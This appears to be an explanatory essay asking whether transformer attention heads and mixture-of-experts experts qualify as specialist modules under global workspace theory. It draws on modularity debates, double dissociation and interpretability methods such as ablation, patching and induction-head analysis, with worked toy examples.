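# Attention heads and mixture-of-experts experts as candidate specialist modules in transformers

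## Global workspace theory and the parts of a transformer

Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness from cognitive psychology. It describes the mind as many specialized processors that work at the same time, mostly outside awareness, and a small shared store, the global workspace, whose contents are available to all of them at once. According to the theory, a person is conscious of whatever the workspace holds at that moment. Bernard Baars set out the theory in the 1980s, and neuroscientists later turned it into a hypothesis about the brain.

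Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. In transformers, attention heads and the "experts" of mixture-of-experts layers look, at first sight, rather like Baars's processors. Researchers now report workspaces in language models, which raises the question of whether these parts count as specialists. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026, presents evidence for a small privileged set of internal representations that a model can report on and reason with. It also acknowledges that a transformer has "no obviously separable input processors". This matters because specialists exchange information through a workspace, so a model without specialists would have at most half of what the theory describes. Heads and experts are the obvious candidates for those specialists.

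### The theory

Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, began by contrasting what people do consciously with what they do unconsciously. Conscious processing is slow, prone to error, and limited to one thing at a time, with a very small capacity, but it can range over any content and relate any two things to each other. Unconscious processing is fast and accurate within a narrow job, and many such jobs run side by side. They can also run when they aren't appropriate, as when someone gets up on a holiday and carries out the routine of dressing for work perfectly.

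To explain the contrast, Baars proposed a collection of unconscious specialists, such as perceptual analysers, syntax systems and planning systems, each highly efficient in its own domain and of little use outside it. A shared workspace lets them exchange information. Specialists compete for access to the workspace, or form coalitions to get a message into it. The workspace then broadcasts the message to the whole system, and any specialist that can use it may respond. Baars compared this broadcast to a television station, and the whole arrangement to an auditorium full of experts with a large blackboard at the front.

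Baars took the idea of a blackboard from artificial intelligence. He based his theory partly on Hearsay, a 1970s speech recognition program in which separate "knowledge sources" for sound, syntax and meaning cooperated through a shared memory, the blackboard, because none of them could resolve an ambiguous stretch of sound alone. He illustrated the process with the children's rhyme "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream", whose opening sounds fit both "I" and "ice". A dictionary specialist can list both words but can't choose between them, while a syntax specialist can add that a sentence seldom starts with "ice". Together they arrive at a reading that neither would have reached alone.

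According to Baars, the workspace has to be small because a global message must be internally consistent. For example, the Necker cube is a line drawing of a box that can appear to face either of two ways, but never both at once. Contradictory messages can coexist among the specialists, but only one can be in the workspace at a time. Baars also held that no central executive assigns the work, and that the specialists themselves determine what to take on.

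*Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) gave the theory a biological form, with modular brain networks as the specialists. It reviewed evidence of how much these networks can do without consciousness. In one experiment, people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five, just after another number had flashed too briefly for them to see. The closer the hidden number was to the visible one, the more it sped up their answers. It also produced activity in the motor cortex that prepared a hand to respond. The hidden number was therefore processed unconsciously at every stage, from perceiving it and interpreting its meaning to preparing a movement.

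Dehaene and Naccache describe the workspace as a network of neurons with long-distance connections, especially dense in the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate. Modules that do not otherwise communicate gain access to each other's content through this network. A module's activity enters the workspace only if attention amplifies and sustains it long enough for many other processes to use it. The same module can therefore contribute to consciousness at one moment and work unconsciously the next, and the workspace has no fixed anatomical border. Dehaene's (2026) lecture slides from the Collège de France still summarize Baars's model in much the original terms. In this model, specialized processors work in parallel, and one coalition at a time sends its outputs to a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts them to all the other processors.

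### One transformer layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and this vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it. McCormick (2025) compares this to an assembly line on which each module adjusts the vector as it passes. The familiar diagram of the stream, a straight line with components branching off and feeding back in, comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

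A standard layer has two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the update at one position as

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$ and the two $\Delta r$ terms are what the sublayers add. In most designs attention goes first, so the feed-forward network reads a stream that attention has already changed. Each sublayer works from a rescaled copy of the stream, which the formula leaves out. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, and obtains a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

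Attention is the step that moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads working side by side. Take a single head at position $i$, and write $x_j$ for the vector that the head reads at position $j$. The head multiplies these vectors by three matrices that it learned in training:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query $q_i$ expresses what position $i$ is looking for, loosely speaking, the key $k_j$ what position $j$ has on offer, and the value $v_j$ the information that would travel if the two matched. The head compares the query with the key of every position up to and including its own, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

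$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose the text so far has three tokens and the scaled comparisons for the third come out at 3, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the head reads almost entirely from the first token. Its output is the weighted sum of the values, which a fourth matrix carries back to the width of the residual stream:

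$$\text{head}(i) = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The queries and keys determine which positions an attention head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it writes as a result. The two functions are separable, so knowing one does not tell you the other.

The attention sublayer's contribution $\Delta r_{\text{attn}}$ is the sum of the outputs of all its heads. Textbooks often describe it instead as concatenating the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying that vector by a single large matrix. The blogger ht0324, in *Transformer Circuits*, a review of the paper by Elhage and colleagues, points out that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. The additive one makes it much easier to think about a head on its own, since each head's output is a separate term in the sum.

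Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and none can read another's output until a later sublayer. They also do not compete to write to the residual stream. Positions compete for a head's attention, because the weights must sum to one, but every head adds its output at every position, whatever the other heads do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* accurately describes the residual stream as a shared memory. However, the workspace in Baars's theory is selective, while the stream takes in every contribution, so the paper looks for the workspace in a small part of what the stream carries.

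The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. It expands the vector it reads into a longer list of numbers and then compresses that list back to the width of the stream. In the version that Herbst and colleagues describe, which is common in recent models, the steps are

$$\mathbf{h} = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x, \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\, \mathbf{h}$$

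where Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and flattens negative ones towards zero, and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The entries of $\mathbf{h}$ are the network's neurons. Each neuron has its own column in $W_{\text{down}}$, so it always adds the same direction to the stream, in an amount that varies with the input. The network reads only one position, but it is not blind to context, because by then the heads have already copied information from earlier tokens into that position's vector.

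### Layers with experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, some or all of the layers replace the single feed-forward network with several, and use only a few of them for each token. The idea is much older than the transformer. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) introduced a procedure for training a system of many separate networks, each of which learns to handle a subset of the training cases. They reported that the procedure divided a vowel discrimination task into subtasks that "a very simple expert network" could solve. Jacobs and Jordan used the word "modular" in the title of a paper from the same period, *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*. Nowlan and Hinton's *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* also described the design as a modular architecture of competing expert networks.

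Both words, then, belonged to the design. They expressed what its inventors wanted the parts to become, and on one small vowel task they had some evidence that the parts did divide up the work. Later designs inherited the name without having to earn it again. An untrained network full of random numbers has "experts" too. (Baars's auditorium of experts is a coincidence of vocabulary and nothing more.)

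The modern form of the layer comes from Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, and their motive was economy. A network with more parameters can absorb more from its training data, but if every parameter takes part in processing every token, the cost grows accordingly. They therefore built layers with up to thousands of experts and ran only a handful per token. These layers sat between the recurrent layers of an older kind of language model, since the transformer was not yet in use, but the same equation now serves in transformers:

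$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

$E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, an ordinary feed-forward network with its own parameters. The weights $g_i$ come from the router, a small network that scores every expert for the current token. In top-$k$ selection, the $k$ experts with the highest scores receive positive weights. The rest get a weight of exactly zero, so the model can skip them. With four experts active per token, a model with 4,096 experts had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 24% lower than models that used the same amount of computation without the extra experts.

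In a toy example, the residual stream has two dimensions, the layer has four experts, and $k$ is 2. The token's vector is $x = (1, 2)$. The router holds one pair of numbers per expert, $(0, 1)$, $(0.5, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$, and multiplies each pair with $x$ to get a score. Expert 1's score is $0 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 2$. Experts 1 and 3 have the two highest scores, which a softmax (the same exponential formula that turns a head's comparisons into weights) converts to 0.73 and 0.27. The outputs of these two experts are invented for the example.

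| Expert | Router score | Weight $g_i$ | Output $E_i(x)$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.73 | (4, 0) | (2.92, 0) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | not computed | none |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.27 | (−2, 2) | (−0.54, 0.54) |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | not computed | none |

The layer adds $y = (2.39, 0.54)$ to the stream. Expert 2 contributed nothing, though it scored only half a point below expert 3, and a slight change in $x$ could have swapped the two. Shazeer and colleagues called such jumps "theoretically scary" but had not seen them cause trouble in practice. A different token with the vector $(1, -2)$ would give scores of −2, 0.5, 1 and 3 and go to experts 4 and 3, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Some designs apply the softmax to all four scores before dropping the two lowest. The first token's weights would then be 0.61 and 0.22, which no longer sum to one.

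Without a correction, this scheme tends to collapse. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the router, which they called the gating network, settled into sending nearly everything to the same few experts. The imbalance reinforced itself because the favoured experts got more training, became better, and so received still higher scores. To counter this, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective. They summed each expert's weights over a batch of tokens, called the total its importance, and penalized the squared coefficient of variation of these totals, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. In the toy layer, a batch of four tokens all routed like $(1, 2)$ gives importances of 2.92, 0, 1.08 and 0, and a penalty of 1.43 before scaling. If two of the four tokens are routed like $(1, -2)$ instead, the penalty falls to 0.46. It is zero only when all four experts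 have equal totals.

A second penalty applies to the estimated number of tokens per expert, because experts of equal importance can still receive different numbers of tokens. One may get a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones. In a 256-expert model trained without either penalty, the busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load and perplexity was 39.8. When the same model was trained with both penalties at a moderate setting, those figures were 1.14 and 35.6. Some translation experiments used a stricter rule that gave every expert exactly the same number of tokens in each training batch.

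All this was done for computing efficiency and prediction quality. Load balancing spreads tokens over experts regardless of content, so the resulting pattern may partly reflect that pressure rather than any expert's specialization in a subject or skill.

Experts also differ from Baars's specialists in how they get their work. His specialists select their own work, and no single system assigns it. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router assigns each token to certain experts, and the others never process it. This alone doesn't disqualify experts as specialists, but the layer matches the theory less closely than the description "many processors, one of which wins" suggests.

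### Parts that come with the design

A transformer's design fixes the boundaries of its attention heads and experts before training starts. Researchers have to analyse the trained network to find other kinds of unit, such as a direction in the residual stream or a group of heads and neurons in different layers that together carry out one task.

Heads and experts are a natural place to start looking for modules because the architecture already defines them, and they are easy to count, compare and remove. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. Because heads are repeated units, a method that works on one will run on all 144 and give comparable results. The same is true of experts. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the models that Herbst and colleagues studied, has eight in every layer and selects two for each token.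 The outputs of heads and experts enter the stream as separate terms of a sum, so a researcher can delete one term and leave the rest of that sum unchanged. In ablation, researchers remove a unit's output, or replace it with a neutral value such as its average, to see what changes.

The convenience of treating a head or an expert as a unit is not evidence that it does one job. Training adjusts all the parameters together to predict the next token, and that objective doesn't require a function to stay within one head or expert. A function may be spread over many units, and a unit may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to, or does, several unrelated things. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which Herbst and colleagues describe, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by storing them in directions that overlap slightly.

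Psychologists faced a version of this problem in reverse. They first defined modules by function, such as recognizing a face or reading a word, and later looked for the brain tissue that might carry them out. Dehaene and Naccache explicitly left open whether each psychological module corresponds to a specific neural circuit. In a transformer, the parts are known from the start, and researchers have to establish what distinct functions, if any, they have.

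## What a part must show to count as a specialist module

Supporters of global workspace theory agree that the mind contains many specialists, but they differ over how specialized and self-contained each must be. They usually call these specialists "modules", a term philosophers and psychologists have argued about since the early 1980s. In the strictest sense, a module is a nearly sealed system that cannot use what the rest of the mind knows, a standard that some well-known areas of the human brain do not meet. In the loosest sense, it is any part with a function, which includes a single artificial neuron. Whether attention heads and experts count as modules therefore depends heavily on which sense one uses.

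### Fodor's nine marks and their successors

The strict sense of "module" comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, which lists nine marks that perceptual and language systems tend to share. The marks and human examples below come from the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). The last column applies the marks to heads and experts.

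| Mark | In people | In a head or an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | One system handles colour, another faces | Open; needs testing |
| Mandatory operation | English speakers can't hear English as mere noise | Every head runs on every token; an expert runs whenever the router selects it |
| Limited central accessibility | Listeners know what a sentence meant, not the steps that led there | Holds by design: only the output enters the stream |
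| Speed | Half a second or less | Much the same for all units of one kind |
| Informational encapsulation | A visual illusion persists after the viewer learns the truth | Depends on what counts as input |
| Shallow outputs | Concepts like DOG, not theoretical ones like PROTON | Unclear, as the mark itself is vague |
| Fixed neural architecture | Dedicated brain tissue | Holds by design |
| Characteristic breakdown | Some injuries impair face recognition alone | Open; ablation bears on it |
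| Characteristic development | Single words at 12 months, complex grammar at 24 | Open; needs snapshots from training |

Several of these marks hold for every head or expert alike, trained or not, so they can't separate specialists from other parts.

Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of the nine features to an appreciable degree, and he considered encapsulation the most important. An encapsulated system uses only its input and information it stores itself. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point different ways. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so the viewer's knowledge evidently doesn't reach the system that judges length.

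This test is awkward to apply to a transformer. An expert is technically encapsulated, since it computes its output from only one vector and its own parameters, but that vector already carries information from earlier layers. A more useful question is which of this information affects the expert's output. Suppose someone proposes that an expert handles chemical formulas. If its output on a formula changed a great deal when the same formula moved from a textbook to a joke, the expert would be using information from outside its supposed domain.

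Coltheart (1999), in *Modularity and cognition*, later loosened the notion of a module. He defines a system as modular if and only if it is domain-specific, and experiments have to establish whether it has any of the other marks.

Peter Carruthers argued in 2006 that the whole mind is modular, including reasoning and planning. Planning draws on all sorts of knowledge, so he could not require encapsulation in Fodor's sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required only that a module lack access to some outside information, not to all of it. In his final account, modules may share parts, and a module needs only two properties: damage can impair it without much effect on other systems, and the rest of the mind cannot access its internal steps.

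Attention heads meet Carruthers's weaker version of encapsulation because of how they are built. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream is 768 numbers wide, but a head's queries, keys and values have only 64 numbers each, so each projection discards most of what the stream carries. An expert usually expands the vector it reads, and nothing in that design excludes information.

Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, pointed out that Fodor himself meant modularity to come in degrees. Their own definition, one of the loosest, counted any functionally specialized mechanism as a module. In 2022 Pietraszewski and Wertz argued that the long dispute over the mind's modularity came from a confusion, because one side meant specialization and the other meant encapsulation. Egeland replied in 2024 that most defenders of modularity had required domain specificity as well. The same confusion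 could easily arise with transformers, since evidence that a head is specialized does little to show whether it is encapsulated.

### What workspace theorists require

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the brain's processors as specialized and largely independent, and call their circuits "fast, parallel, and encapsulated". If "encapsulated" has Fodor's meaning here, it fits badly with the rest of their theory. A processor that nothing outside could influence could not use a broadcast, and on their account conscious access also amplifies activity in the circuits that first extracted the information. Counting the broadcast as one more input removes the conflict, but the processor is then open to whatever the workspace holds.

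The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, avoids this problem by setting a weaker requirement. He describes modules as specialized processes that operate largely in isolation but might exchange some information unconsciously. One of his examples is the process that retrieves the names of ancient Chinese philosophers without also bringing German philosophers or dog breeds to mind.

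The most explicit condition comes from researchers who turn theories of consciousness into indicators, features that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and many co-authors drew four indicators from global workspace theory, the first of which is "multiple specialised systems capable of operating in parallel". They did not require these systems to be encapsulated, or to be dedicated components with functions assigned before training. They read the theory as depending mainly on the process that integrates the modules, and less on the modules' exact nature. The journal version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), uses indicators to inform a person's credence that a system is conscious, not to pass or fail the system.

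In July 2026, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long restated the condition in a commentary on Anthropic's workspace paper, asking for specialized subsystems that operate in parallel and are "capable of sophisticated internal computational work". The quoted phrase is new, and it matters for heads and experts because nothing else in the condition would exclude very simple parts. They doubt that language models have such modules, but they also call the theory's picture of the human brain contested and probably idealized.

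### Seven tests

Together, these accounts yield seven things to check about a head or an expert.

| Test | Who requires it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Selective input or function | Fodor, Coltheart, Barrett and Kurzban, workspace theorists | Which text makes the unit active and what it then writes, compared with other units |
| Causal contribution | Carruthers; implied wherever a module has a function | Change in the model's predictions when researchers ablate the unit, or replace its activity on one input with its activity on another |
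| Same job across contexts | Coltheart, if "domain-specific" is to mean anything | How much of the unit's activity the proposed job explains over a broad sample of text |
| Some independence from other units | Fodor strictly; Carruthers and Schwitzgebel in part | How far the unit's output changes with information irrelevant to its job |
| Enough internal computation | Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long | Whether a much simpler function could reproduce the unit's output |
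| Parallel operation | Baars, Dehaene and Naccache, Butlin and colleagues | The order of computation in the design |
| Exchange with a shared workspace | Workspace theorists only | Whether the unit's output enters the workspace, and whether changing the workspace changes that output |

Even before training, a network's parts operate in parallel and its experts are their final size. Evidence that training has produced specialists must therefore come mainly from selectivity, causal contribution and consistency across contexts.

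Selectivity is weak evidence of specialization without a baseline. Even a router with random parameters would give each expert a somewhat different mix of words, because similar vectors receive similar scores. Selective activity also does not show that a unit has a function. An expert may be active mostly on legal text but add something to the residual stream that later layers do not use, in which case ablation would reveal no effect. If removing a unit damages every prediction about equally, the unit clearly matters, but its function may be general rather than specialized.

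A specialist module must both send information to a workspace and receive information from it. The order of the layers limits this, because a head can't read what a later layer writes in the same forward pass. According to Anthropic's paper, the workspace is mainly in the middle layers. Heads in early layers could therefore send information to it, but they could receive its contents only after the model had produced a token and read it back in.

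Fodor objected that a wholly modular mind would need some general-purpose mechanism to send each piece of information to the right module. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barrett replied that modules could select suitable material from a common pool, much as an enzyme binds only to molecules that fit it. Attention heads are closer to Barrett's picture, while the router that sends inputs to the experts is the kind of mechanism Fodor described.

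None of these authors says how well a part must do on these tests to count as a specialist module. Fodor's remark about degrees suggests that a part can meet most of them partly. But it must make some causal contribution, because a part that contributes nothing has no work to specialize in.

### Where to set the bar

If the standard for a module is too low, the modules condition becomes trivial to meet. For example, a neuron that is active on French text has a function, affects the output, and runs alongside thousands of others. It is a module on Barrett and Kurzban's notion, and so is nearly every neuron that training has made useful. Even a very small neural network would then meet the condition, so meeting it would be no reason to compare a language model with the mind that Baars described.

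The requirement of sophisticated internal work rules out this result, but it doesn't specify how sophisticated the work must be. A neuron computes one or two weighted sums and applies a simple function. An attention head does more to compute its attention weights, but once these are fixed, its output is a linear function of its inputs. An expert combines many neurons, often thousands, and can compute quite complicated functions, so experts meet the requirement better than heads do. Both are much simpler than Baars's own examples, which included whole systems for syntax and planning, and a head may be easier to defend as a component of a specialist than as a specialist.

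A strict test has the opposite problem of excluding too much. Global workspace theory describes the human mind, so it cannot depend on a test that the brain's own processors fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several examples of brain areas with more than one function. Researchers once thought the fusiform face area was dedicated to faces, but it is also involved in perceiving cars and birds. Broca's area, which they had associated with speech production, also plays a role in recognizing actions, sequencing them and imagining movement.

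Encapsulation has similar problems. In the McGurk effect, people who hear the syllable "ba" while watching a mouth say "ga" report hearing "da". Defenders of encapsulation can answer that speech perception is a single system that uses both eyes and ears. In the double flash illusion, people who see one flash with two beeps report two flashes. The same answer is harder to give here, because no single specialized system plausibly handles both flashes and beeps.

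Michael Anderson, who collected much of the evidence that brain regions serve several tasks, proposed that functional modules don't need regions of their own, so one region could belong to several modules. Likewise, a polysemantic head may fail as a specialist by itself but still belong to several specialist groups. Whether the boundaries of such groups are objective is a separate problem. A reasonable standard would require a single head or expert to do one recognizable kind of work most of the time and to have more internal structure than a neuron, but not to be more specialized than a brain area.

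### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists traditionally look for modules by studying which abilities survive brain damage. A patient who loses one ability but keeps another shows a single dissociation, which is weak evidence for separate modules. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) illustrates why with the example of a damaged knee. A person with a damaged knee may be able to walk but not run, even though both depend on the knee, because running puts more strain on it.

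A double dissociation requires two patients with opposite patterns. For example, one patient reads concrete words much better than abstract ones, and another reads abstract words better. Difficulty alone can't explain both cases, so researchers usually infer that the two abilities rely on separate modules. Many accept the argument even when both patients are impaired in both abilities, as long as each is clearly worse at a different one.

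Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, found a double dissociation in an artificial network with no separable components. The network came from Plaut and Shallice's *Deep Dyslexia* (1993), where it modelled a reading disorder in which people may read "river" as "ocean". It goes from spelling to meaning and from meaning to pronunciation, and feedback connections, called the clean-up pathway, help it settle on a pattern of meaning. Plaut deleted connections at random. According to Malharin and colleagues, damage on the spelling side mostly impaired the reading of abstract words, while damage to the clean-up pathway mostly impaired the reading of concrete ones. But random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, so two networks with equal damage in the same place could look like two patients who had lost different modules.

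A likely reason for the average difference is that concrete words have more features of meaning in these models, and those features tend to occur together. The clean-up connections can restore more of a concrete word's meaning when damage garbles the input, but concrete words lose that advantage when the clean-up connections themselves are damaged.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had only one layer for spelling and one for meaning. They trained ten networks on 80 short words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to connections between the two layers usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies showed the opposite. Damage to connections within the meaning layer hurt almost only concrete words. The researchers took this as a sign that partial modularity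 had emerged in training.

Some modellers reject the general lesson, arguing that a fully distributed network shows only single dissociations once it is large enough to rule out accidents of small scale. But McClelland and Lupyan describe another way to get contrasting deficits from one integrated network, in this case one that inflects verbs. Deleting connections hurts irregular verbs more than regular ones, while a hearing deficit that obscures the regular ending hurts regular verbs more.

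Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure. Martin Davies takes a more moderate view in *Double Dissociation*. He holds that separate modules may be the best explanation of a particular case even when others are possible, and that network models have added rival explanations. Davies's position is more useful for transformers because researchers can still use double dissociations as evidence while looking for other possible causes.

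Chance is one such rival explanation, because a transformer has many units to choose from. Suppose that, by accident, half of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matter slightly more for one task and the other half slightly more for another. Then 72 × 72 = 5,184 of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads show a lopsided double dissociation. A single striking pair is therefore weak evidence. Researchers need to show that the effect is unusual compared with the effects of removing other heads and of random removals of similar size.

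### Parts that others can replace

Ablation can also make a specialist look useless. Suppose two heads each add 2 points to the score of the correct next token, and the token needs only 1 of those points to remain the highest-scoring token. The model's prediction changes only if both heads are removed. Someone who removed heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes anything.

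A unit is redundant if removing it barely affects the model's performance, either because the unit does little or because other units can do the same work. A unit that does little is not a specialist, but one that others can replace may still be. To find out, researchers have to measure what the unit contributes in the intact network and remove it together with its likely substitutes.

Redundancy alone should not disqualify a head or an expert, because workspace theorists do not require specialists to be irreplaceable. Brains also have structurally different parts that can do the same work, a property biologists call degeneracy. A rat, for instance, can return to food by remembering the place or by repeating the turn it made last time, and the two methods depend on different brain structures. A rat that loses one method through brain damage may still reach the food by the other, but this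 does not show that the damaged structure did nothing before.

Redundancy can change what counts as the module. Carruthers requires that damage be able to impair a module selectively. If three heads can each do the same job, only removing all three impairs that job, so by his standard the module is the group. Coltheart's definition has no such requirement, so three domain-specific heads could count as three modules even if they all did the same thing.

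## Finding out what an attention head does

To work out what a head does, researchers have to find which positions it reads from, what it writes, and which later parts of the model use the result. They usually look first at the head's attention pattern, then calculate how much its output raises or lowers the scores of particular next tokens, and finally replace its activity during a run to see how the prediction changes. The first two steps use a record of the model running normally and take much less computation than the third, which is the only experiment.

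### Attention patterns

A head's attention pattern is the set of weights $a_{ij}$ that it computes for a given text. Plotted as a grid, these weights show how strongly each position reads from each earlier one, and the pattern can closely resemble grammatical relations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how Clark and colleagues (2019) found heads that linked verbs to their direct objects ("baked" to "cake") and pronouns to the people they referred to ("her" to "lawyer"). Such patterns suggest that these heads are grammatical specialists, but are not enough to establish it.

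Attention weights show where a head reads but not what it writes. A head that attends to "cake" might write that the word is a noun, that the text is about food, or hardly anything. Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads sometimes attend to a default position, such as the start of the text, when they find no match, and that the value vectors there are small. So they multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector at that position, which gives the size of the vector the head moves from there. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and "cake" a weight of 0.1, but the value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The vector it moves from "cake" is then more than five times as large as the one from the first token, though the weights alone suggest that the first token matters more.

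Earlier heads may also have copied other information into the vector at "cake", so a head that attends there may be picking up that information instead.

According to Kadem and Zheng, Jain and Wallace (2019) gave models attention weights very different from those they had learned and still obtained the same predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing tokens with high attention often made little difference, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes ruined the result. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) responded by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes. A readable attention pattern is plausible but may not be faithful. Patterns are more reliable for ruling things out, because a head with almost no weight on a position can hardly be moving information from it.

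### Direct logit attribution

The next step is to measure what the head writes. A model's score for token $t$, which researchers call its logit, is the dot product of the final residual stream vector with $u_t$, the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to $t$. Each head's output is a separate term in that vector, so it contributes a separate term to the score:

$$\text{effect of head } h \text{ on token } t = u_t \cdot \text{head}_h(i)$$

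Here $i$ is the position from which the model predicts the next token. Calculating this term is called direct logit attribution. For example, take a two-dimensional stream in which the row for "Mary" is $(1, 0)$ and the row for "John" is $(0.5, -1)$. A head that writes $(2, -1)$ raises the score of "Mary" by 2 and the score of "John" by $1 + 1 = 2$, so it doesn't help the model choose between them. A head that writes $(1, 1)$ raises "Mary" by 1 and lowers "John" by 0.5. Its output is a shorter vector, but it moves the two scores 1.5 points apart. Researchers therefore often report a head's effect on the difference between two scores, called the logit difference.

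One complication is that the model rescales the final vector before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, and the scale depends on the combined output of all the parts. Researchers usually handle this by holding the scale fixed at its value for that run.

Direct logit attribution misses any effect a head has through later layers. A head in layer 2 may hardly affect the scores directly and yet determine what ten later heads attend to. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a head that helps with translation between English, French and German, in layer 7 of a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. As the model writes the German version of a sentence, this head attends to the English or French word whose translation should come next. But it doesn't always raise the score of the correct German word directly, and the researchers guessed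 that later layers have to process its output further.

### Patching

Activation patching tests what information a head's output carries. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in some respect, save the head's output from one run, and insert it into the other. If the prediction changes, the head's output must carry information that differs between the inputs and that the model uses.

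The choice of the second input therefore affects what a patch can show. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Their second input had the same grammatical structure but three unrelated names. A patch from it can show that a head carries information about the names, but not that it carries information about the grammar, because the grammar is the same in both sentences.

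An activation patch affects everything downstream of the head, so it can't tell a head that raises the score of "Mary" from one that helps another head to do so. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. To find out whether head A influences the answer through the queries of a later head B, they do the following:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
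2. Run the original sentence again with A's output from the other sentence, while holding all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Save the query that head B would compute under these conditions.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only B's query to the saved one, and measure the scores.

Step 2 blocks any route from A to B that passes through a third head, though feed-forward networks between A and B still respond. If the logit difference falls in step 4, A contributes to the answer by influencing where B attends.

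Patching provides causal evidence, but only about the inputs and the measure the researchers chose. It also puts the model into states that no real text would produce, because one head's output comes from a run on a different sentence.

### How an induction head works

The best-known discovery in this line of work is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues reverse engineered in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. If the current token appeared earlier in the text, an induction head finds the token that followed it there and raises that token's score. For example, after "Ada Byron met Ada", it raises the score of "Byron".

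No single head could do this from the tokens alone. To predict "Byron", the head at the second "Ada" has to attend to a position that comes right after another "Ada", but the vector at "Byron" initially contains no information about the token before it. A previous-token head in the first layer adds that information by attending from each position to the one before it and copying information from there.

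| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Induction head's weight, reading from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | nothing useful | 0.02 |
| 2 | Byron | "comes after Ada" | 0.95 |
| 3 | met | "comes after Byron" | 0.02 |
| 4 | Ada | "comes after met" | 0.02 |

The weights are invented, but they follow from the attention formula if the comparison comes out at 4 for position 2 and at 0 for the others. To see why position 2 stands out, write $M$ for the product $W_O W_V$ of the previous-token head. After the first layer, the vector at position $j$ is roughly $x_j + M x_{j-1}$, and the induction head in the second layer computes its keys from this vector. Leaving aside what the first layer adds to the query, the comparison is

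$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K M x_{j-1})$$

The second term compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. The trained matrices make this term large when the two tokens are the same, so the head attends to "Byron" because "Ada" comes before it. The value and output matrices then copy "Byron" into the stream at position 4, in a form that raises its score.

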